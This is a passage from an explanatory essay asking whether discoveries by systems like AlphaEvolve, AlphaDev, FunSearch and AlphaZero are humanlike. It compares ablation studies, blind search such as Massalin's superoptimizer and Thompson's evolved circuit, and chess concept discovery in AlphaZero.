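The optimiser itself does look like human work. Novikov and colleagues print the changes AlphaEvolve made to it. One change replaces Adam, a standard method for adjusting coefficients, with AdamW, a well-known variant that also shrinks them a little at each step. Others add functions with sensible names, such as `soft_clip`, and comments such as "Add noise to the target tensor (robustness)".

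The code and its comments are easy to read, but the comments can mislead a programmer about what the code does. One comment describes a penalty meant to push complex coefficients towards whole numbers or multiples of ½. One component of this penalty measures how far the real and imaginary parts each are from the nearest multiple of ½, then uses only the smaller distance. For 0.5 + 0.3i the distances are 0 and 0.2, so this component is 0 and does not correct the imaginary part. Another component, which measures the distance to whole numbers, still penalises the coefficient. Elsewhere, a comment about using smaller starting values is followed by one about using slightly larger ones, and the code below them multiplies the scale by 0.2.

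### GPT-4 and the swap move

Shortly after DeepMind announced AlphaDev in June 2023, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of the University of Wisconsin–Madison posted on Twitter a conversation he'd had with GPT-4. He had given it the human-written routine for sorting three numbers and asked it to look for improvements. GPT-4 suggested removing the copy instruction that AlphaDev had left out. Most of its training data dated from before AlphaDev's routines became public, so it probably hadn't memorised the answer.

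GPT-4 pointed out the saving after Papailiopoulos had supplied the routine and asked the right question, so the conversation isn't evidence that it could have written the routine from nothing, as AlphaDev did. Papailiopoulos also knew that there was an instruction to remove, and one success isn't enough to tell how often the same request would lead to a wrong suggestion. The routine has only 18 instructions, and 13 inputs are enough to test each shortened version, so a simple program could try deleting each instruction in turn with 234 test runs.

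AlphaDev-S, which makes random edits, had also matched AlphaDev's 17 instructions when it started from a human sorting network. Reinforcement learning, random edits and a language model can therefore all lead to the same saving. Someone reading the shortened routine couldn't tell which method had removed the instruction.

### Programs from different generators

AlphaDev and FunSearch both wrote programs, so they make a second pair to set beside the two matrix systems.

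| System | What its generator learned from | Form of the result | How far people could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | Its own games and random cubes | Coefficients | They found a general rule in the skew-symmetric schemes, but none for the 47-product scheme |
| AlphaEvolve | Human text and code | Coefficients | They found symmetries in the 48-product scheme, but not why 48 products are enough |
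| AlphaDev | Its own games | Processor instructions | A few sentences explain the swap move |
| FunSearch | Human code | Python functions | One function revealed a symmetry, while a bin-packing rule remained opaque |

The results from AlphaEvolve and FunSearch are not clearly more readable than the others, as they would be if training on human work were the main cause of readability. The swap move is the easiest of these results to explain, and it came from a system that started without any example routines. The comparison is rough, though, because there is much less to explain in a 17-instruction program than in a cap set in eight dimensions.

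AlphaGeometry's language model was trained only on machine-generated theorems. The system's proofs still resemble students' work because people wrote the rules that its deduction engine applies. Although GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human mathematics, the points it suggested adding to diagrams were much less useful than those from AlphaGeometry's model.

A better test of the hypothesis would use reinforcement learning from scratch to write the same Python functions as FunSearch. Alhussein Fawzi told Davis in December 2023 that his team had first tried reinforcement learning on the mathematical objects themselves, but the approach didn't look promising, particularly on large problems. They had not tried it on functions.

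### Short code

FunSearch tends to produce short code partly because its designers made it favour shorter programs when choosing which ones to show its language model, Codey. Codey itself may also tend towards short code. Davis finds this plausible but knows of no evidence for it, since nobody outside Google has carefully examined the code Codey was trained on.

Short programs can be simpler than the human methods they replace. In one problem that Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave FunSearch, a noisy channel carries seven symbols, numbered 0 to 6 and arranged in a ring, and a receiver may confuse any symbol with its neighbours. The task is to choose as many five-symbol messages as possible so that the receiver can always tell them apart. Using only symbols 0, 2 and 4 gives 3⁵ = 243 messages, but the largest known set has 367. Mathematicians had found a set of that size by solving a related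 problem and converting the answer with heuristics, whereas FunSearch's program builds one directly.

For a ring of nine symbols, a FunSearch program just a couple of lines long matches the best known sizes for every message length from three to seven. Romera-Paredes and colleagues present the program as something for mathematicians to analyse, so people still had to explain even a program this short.

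A program's length is a poor guide to how well people will understand it. FunSearch's cap set program became longer when its developers made it easier to interpret, and its opaque bin-packing rule is shorter than the one experts could explain.

AlphaEvolve users can also have a language model grade programs on qualities such as simplicity, and either add the grade to the score or discard programs that fail. A readable result is then not good evidence that the generator naturally writes readable code, because simplicity was part of the objective.

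### Removing parts of the system

Romera-Paredes and colleagues changed one part of FunSearch at a time and ran each version five times, aiming to find a complete set of 3,003 symmetric strings, a step towards the new cap set bound.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of several | 0 of 5 |
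| No evolution, only the starting prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

FunSearch did especially badly without evolution or the skeleton. Without the skeleton, the model had to write code that put all the strings in order, rather than code that scored one string at a time. Much of FunSearch's success therefore depended on how people had divided up the problem.

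StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, still found sets large enough to beat the record that stood before FunSearch. It didn't find a complete set, but that is weak evidence that it is worse than Codey. If the two models were equally good and two of their ten runs succeeded, both successes would fall among Codey's five runs 22% of the time.

Novikov and colleagues later reported that FunSearch gained nothing from larger models, but gave no measurements. This would make sense if the model knew too little about the task to use any extra mathematical ability, as Davis argues.

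The version with random edits is the most relevant to readability, because it still writes Python functions for the same skeleton, but without a language model. An edit could, for example, take the median of a string's digits and then the remainder after dividing by −7, which a programmer would have no reason to do. The team tried to design edits that could rebuild FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding more operations they had to add by hand.

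That experiment could have tested whether the language model makes programs easier to read, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues compared only the scores. They don't report whether mathematicians could understand the programs that random edits produced.

The tests of AlphaEvolve have the same limitation. Novikov and colleagues removed five features, one at a time, from the search for matrix multiplication programs, and ran each version three times. The results were significantly worse when the system used only a small language model, and also when it lacked evolution, the background information in the prompt, the model's revisions to its own instructions, or the freedom to change the whole file.

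Georgiev and colleagues also measured scores, not readability, when they compared 50 runs of a cheap model with 20 runs of an expensive one. But only stronger models found the most elaborate Nikodym sets, so a stronger model may produce better results that are harder to follow.

### Language models without evolution

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how much the evolutionary part adds when the language model is strong. The simplest method asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best. A second method generates programs in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

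They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and had a budget of $20 per problem. The independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the batches did so on six. The table shows five of the nine problems. Smaller numbers are better in the first two rows, and larger numbers are better in the rest.

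| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points at distances as equal as possible | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Uncertainty inequality | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

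The experiment included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because the runs are expensive. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but was probably much larger. AlphaEvolve's lead on the sphere problem could come from that budget, expert advice, or a better search.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier tests, in which removing evolution made the results much worse. The models may partly explain the difference. Codey was given little beyond earlier functions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro received a description of the problem and could write a complete search program at once.

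This supports the first half of the hypothesis. Independent samples are close to what a language model writes unaided, so when they match the evolved results, the model evidently learned useful methods in training. The results may still be hard to explain, because a model can write an ordinary optimisation program that finds an irregular list of numbers, as AlphaEvolve's did for matrices.

Some humanlike ideas also come from the person writing the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles suggests putting larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges, and names a suitable software package. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If the final packing has large circles in the middle, a reader can't tell whether the idea came from the model's training or from the prompt.

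The human source is easier to trace in one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments. They gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper about Nikodym sets and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction as code. It succeeded after a few hundred rounds, then improved the result slightly by adding small heuristics that happened to work well for small primes but had no general justification. The final construction was mostly human work.

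How people formulate a problem can matter even more. For the uncertainty inequality, every method in the table reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a larger class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved to 0.3482 on the same budget.

### Reinforcement learning on top of human data

Some newer systems combine the two approaches. Novikov and colleagues mention work by Surina and colleagues, who use reinforcement learning to keep training the language model while evolution runs. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) also train the model during the search.

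Training a model with a reward based only on a program's score could make its programs less humanlike, because that reward doesn't favor familiar code. But the effect might be small, since ordinary programming methods often score well. A good test would compare programs with similar scores from the same model before and after training, so that the comparison isn't just between weak programs and strong ones.

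One Lean user blamed AlphaProof's odd syntax on how much it had learned from its own attempts. This hints that reinforcement learning may make proofs look strange, but it is one reader's impression rather than a comparison of AlphaProof's style before and after the training. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily have this effect on a language model's mathematics. Google also used it to train the version of Gemini Deep Think that won a gold medal in 2025, and the olympiad's graders found most of that model's English proofs easy to follow.

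### What the comparisons support

Language models make the search programs more familiar by using recognisable methods, names and comments. They also find good programs much faster than random edits do. There is weaker evidence that they make the final discoveries easier to explain. Whether people could explain a result depended heavily on its form and size, and on whether an expert found a pattern in it.

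There may be no study that directly measures how humanlike the results of language models are compared with those of systems trained from scratch. Such a study could have both write programs in the same language for the same problem. Experts would then read these programs alongside human ones, without knowing the source of each, and try to explain how they work and predict where they will fail.

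## Whether the strangeness comes from wide search or from alien thinking

People usually explain an odd-looking solution in one of two ways. The system may have tried far more candidates than a person could, under an objective that ignored elegance, or it may think with concepts that people lack. Programs that learn nothing have produced very strange designs, so a strange result doesn't require such concepts. But a study of AlphaZero found chess concepts that seem to be new to people, and four top grandmasters appear to have learned some of them.

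### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If wide search is the reason | If alien concepts are the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the learned network | Odd results still appear if the search can try enough candidates | The odd results disappear |
| Change the objective | The oddness changes or disappears | Some of the same unfamiliar ideas turn up under different objectives |
| Examine the network | It contains familiar concepts, or rough estimates that speed up the search | It contains concepts that people lack and that affect its choices |

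Searches without a neural network have matched or beaten some of the discoveries made with one. AlphaDev-S and exhaustive search found sorting routines as short as AlphaDev's, and random walks through flip graphs beat AlphaTensor on 5×5 matrices. Changing the objective has also changed the style of the results. AlphaEvolve arranged thin triangles irregularly when optimizing for one particular number of triangles, and more regularly when a single program had to work for every number.

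A search that fails without the network is harder to interpret. Starting from an empty program, AlphaDev found a sorting routine, but AlphaDev-S, which lacks the network, never did. The network clearly helped, but perhaps only by steering the search away from hopeless programs, which an experienced programmer could also do. Changing the objective doesn't settle the question either, because a system with alien concepts might use different ones for different goals. Only examining the network can show directly what it has learned.

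### A four-instruction program from blind search

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that finds the shortest list of processor instructions for a given job. It tries every list of one instruction, then every list of two, and so on, skipping sequences that a shorter one could replace. Cox (2008), in a blog post also called *Superoptimizer*, writes that it works by "sheer dumb luck". The program has no neural network and learns nothing from the lists it rejects. It could test 50,000 lists per second and found programs of up to 12 instructions in several hours on a computer of the time.

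One task was to compute the sign of a number x as −1, 0 or 1. Most programmers would compare x with zero and jump to a different instruction depending on the result. According to Massalin, this typically takes eight instructions, although clever programmers can do it in six. The superoptimizer found a program with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps. In the table, register X starts with the number and register R ends with the answer.

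| Instruction | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add X to itself | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract R and the carry from R | R = −1 | R = 0 | R = 0 |
| Negate X and subtract the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Add R and the carry to R | R = −1 | R = 0 | R = 1 |

The carry is a single bit that the processor sets when a result doesn't fit in a register. Doubling a negative number pushes its leading bit, which marks it as negative, into the carry. The second instruction leaves R equal to minus the carry, whatever R held before. The third sets the carry unless x is zero. The last doubles R and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 = −1 for a negative number.

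Programmers normally use the carry flag to add numbers too long for one register. In this program, it stores first whether x is negative and then whether x is nonzero. The program scored well because length was the only criterion. Massalin calls the logic "really convoluted" but explains it in a paragraph.

Another program converts two decimal digits, each stored in half a byte, into an ordinary binary number. The digits of 47 are stored as 4 × 16 + 7 = 71. A person would probably separate the digits, multiply the 4 by 10 and add the 7. The superoptimizer's program instead computes 2 × 4 = 8 and subtracts it three times, which gives 71 − 24 = 47. This works for any two digits because the stored value contains 16 times the first digit, and subtracting 6 times that digit leaves 10 times it.

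People also learned reusable tricks from the results, though the search had no representation of them. The first two instructions of the sign program turn any number's sign into −1 or 0, and the same pair appears in a program for absolute values. A different sequence, which selects one of two numbers without a jump, appears in programs for finding the larger or smaller of them. Massalin thought one of the most interesting results was this better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions fit together.

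### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

Evolutionary search has produced a stranger design, which its maker could explain only in part. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit distinguishes a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

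The circuit could use 100 cells in one corner of the chip, each able to perform a simple logical operation. It had no clock or other timing component. A signal passes through a cell in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, so many people thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. Thompson started with 50 random strings. He loaded each one into the real chip, played the tones and scored it by how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. The better strings had more offspring, with a few random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly.

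A digital designer treats each cell as having only two outputs, 0 and 1. The evolving circuits used the continuous voltages in between, and some produced waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". To find which cells the finished circuit needed, he fixed cells at constant values and checked whether it still worked. It needed only 32, and some of those had no wired path to the output. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields, but had not established which.

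Evolution could use such effects because the score rewarded the right output, whether or not anyone could follow how the circuit produced it. Engineers usually divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts can affect one another, because otherwise they would have to calculate everything at once. Thompson argues that evolution doesn't need these limits, because it tests the whole circuit without predicting its behaviour.

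The search ran about 250,000 tests, with 50 circuits in each of 5,000 generations, far fewer than the 12 million programs AlphaDev examined. The freedom from engineers' usual rules therefore probably mattered more than the number of candidates.

That freedom also made the circuit fragile. It worked perfectly across the range of about 10 °C in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and evolution needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance. He proposed testing future circuits on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that a circuit tied to the quirks of one chip would no longer score well.

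### Gravitational-wave detectors with lasers at the far ends

A gravitational-wave detector measures tiny ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. Each of the American LIGO detectors splits a laser beam in two and sends the two beams along 4-kilometre arms at right angles to each other. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other, which changes how the beams combine when they return.

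In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better detector layouts, starting with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam between two directions. Every part has adjustable settings, and making a mirror completely transparent effectively removes it, so changing the settings can turn the grid into many different detectors. A 3×3-cell grid has up to 187 adjustable settings.

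Krenn and colleagues' program, Urania, runs 1,000 optimisations at once. Each adjusts a detector's settings to improve its simulated sensitivity, much like the optimiser behind AlphaEvolve's matrix scheme. Urania also adds a little noise to avoid getting stuck, and removes parts that have no effect. The method is a numerical search that adjusts the detector itself, not a network trained to design detectors, although the team calls it artificial intelligence.

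In simulation, Urania found 50 designs that were more sensitive than Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, in the frequency range each was designed for. Krenn and colleagues had optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings, so the gains required new layouts as well as better adjustment. For signals from exploding stars, the best design was 1.6 times as sensitive on average, which could make 3.8 times as many explosions detectable. These comparisons included several kinds of noise, but the researchers analysed noise from heat separately.

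Unusually, most of the designs studied in detail send a separate laser into each arm from its side, instead of one beam into both arms from the corner. A beam splitter sits where the arms meet. One design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser.

This arrangement has two outputs at the corner, each containing strong laser light and a faint signal from the gravitational wave. If the lasers are exactly out of step, the laser light has opposite signs at the two outputs, but the signal has the same sign. In simplified numbers, one output might be 100 + 1 and the other −100 + 1. Blocking one output with a mirror combines its light with the light at the other, so the laser light cancels and the signal doubles to 2. The beam splitter also does the work of two mirrors in LIGO, one that recycles laser light and one that shapes the signal.

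After the search, Krenn and colleagues worked out how the designs function by simplifying them and identifying what each part did. Some designs let the laser light out of both outputs and use it to amplify the signal and reduce noise. The side-mounted lasers look odd because people were used to LIGO's layout, but a physicist can explain why they work.

Urania only adjusted numbers, but its progress could also be mistaken for insight. Its scores hardly improved for long periods and then jumped when it found a new strategy, as a person's might after having an idea. A sudden improvement is therefore no better evidence of a new concept than a strange design is.

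### Wireless chips and a network that predicts

In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University reported wireless chips designed with the help of a neural network. Some of the metal patterns that guide radio signals on the chips look almost random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them.

The network predicted how a given pattern would transmit and reflect signals, which engineers normally calculate with a slow simulation. A search algorithm could then compare many patterns quickly and choose those with the best predicted performance. Fast predictions help a great deal because even a 10×10 grid of squares, each either metal or empty, allows about 10³⁰ patterns.

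A network used in this way reduces the computation a wide search needs. AlphaDev's network did something similar when it predicted running times, though it also suggested instructions. Sengupta's network must have learned regularities in how metal shapes affect radio signals, some of which people may not know. But its accurate predictions don't show that it learned a new principle of good design, because the search would favour the same patterns if a perfect simulation had scored them.

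### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

The most direct evidence for alien concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero's network that don't appear in human games, then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along the line of play AlphaZero chose with those along lines it considered and rejected. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers. The chosen line gives (3, 5) and then (4, 2), while a rejected line gives (2, 4) and then (1, 6). The first number is higher in the chosen line at both steps, while the second is higher only at the first step. The first number could therefore represent something AlphaZero chose moves to increase, such as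 the activity of its pieces.

One of the real layers has 16,384 numbers, and a candidate concept is a weighted combination of as few of them as possible. The method also looks for combinations whose values stay lower in the chosen line, since a plan may be meant to prevent something.

Schut and colleagues then eliminated 97.6% of the candidates by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept and testing it on others. The weaker version improved more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the concepts contained something useful.

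A concept counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's weights more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games could. This test eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. It is a reasonable test of whether an idea is unusual in human play, but it can't prove that no player has ever thought of it.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

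| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before and 24 of 51 (47%) after. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. With four people and so few puzzles, differences in difficulty could have affected the scores. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves. A better test would have had other grandmasters study unrelated AlphaZero positions before solving the same final puzzles. The researchers made a similar comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not with people. They call the human study a proof of concept. It would be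 hard for outsiders to repeat because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary.

In one puzzle that illustrates such a concept, the grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops the piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn. The bishop then retreated to e3, where the grandmaster had wanted it.

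The detour's only effect was to bring Black's pawn to h6, which left the king more exposed. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually value a queen at 9 points and the other two pieces at 6 together, so this looks like a bad exchange. Schut and colleagues explain that White is better after the exchange if the pawn is on h6 and loses if it isn't.

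Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen. The unfamiliar part was combining the two in this position, with no immediate gain to justify the sacrifice. A grandmaster called another plan based on the same concept useful but "not natural". That grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on the concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of its pieces than people do and switches more easily between the two sides of the board. They also point out that it was trained to play the best move, while people may play to exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time, so part of the difference could come from its objective. The researchers find it hard to say what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, so a player may learn to use an idea that nobody can yet put into words.

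### Familiar and unfamiliar concepts in one network

AlphaZero's network also contains many concepts that people already had. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained simple models to predict human chess concepts from the numbers inside the network. The predictions were accurate for many concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game and was not rewarded for humanlike play.

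In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations".

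The accuracy figures alone don't fully support that description. A low score shows that a human concept is hard to read from a layer, but an unfamiliar concept hasn't necessarily replaced it. The layer might have discarded information that was no longer needed to choose a move. Schut and colleagues have stronger evidence because they looked for specific new concepts and tested whether those concepts helped a student play.

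These studies don't show what AlphaTensor, AlphaDev or AlphaProof learned, since those systems trained on different tasks. AlphaTensor's network learned something from smaller matrices that helped with larger ones, but it could have been an unfamiliar idea or just a better estimate of which moves were worth trying. Researchers could compare chosen and rejected moves in these systems too, because all three use tree search. Testing whether people can learn the results would be harder, since TensorGame has no expert human players.

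### Why the product can't decide between them

The superoptimizer, Thompson's evolutionary search and Urania had no trained network, so learned concepts can't explain their strange designs. Wide search under a narrow objective is enough to explain the superoptimizer's programs and Urania's detectors. Thompson tested far fewer candidates, and his circuit is probably strange because the score rewarded only the right output, so designs that broke engineers' usual rules could still score well. Wide search probably also explains AlphaDev's swap move, since random edits to a human routine produced an equally short program, but a system that also learns could still develop new concepts.

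Chess provides some evidence of a mild form of alien thinking. AlphaZero seems to combine familiar ideas in ways that people had not learned to use, but experts can apparently learn some of these combinations from a few examples.

Search and concepts are also hard to separate in AlphaZero, because its training adjusts the network to favour the moves that tree search selects. A concept in the network may therefore summarise what worked in millions of earlier searches. That wouldn't make the concept less real, since a person's intuition also comes partly from experience.

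Schut and colleagues cite AlphaGo's move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge unique to machines. The move alone can't establish that it came from such knowledge, because tree search can select a move to which the network initially assigned a low probability. To find out where the move came from, a researcher would need to know how highly the network rated the resulting position before the search looked further ahead, and what in the network produced that rating.

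An exhaustive search found the four-instruction sign program in 1987. If AlphaDev had found it instead, people might well have taken it as evidence of an alien way of thinking. The opposite mistake is also possible. AlphaZero's bishop move to g5 looks ordinary, and someone who saw only that move would have no reason to suspect the queen sacrifice behind it.
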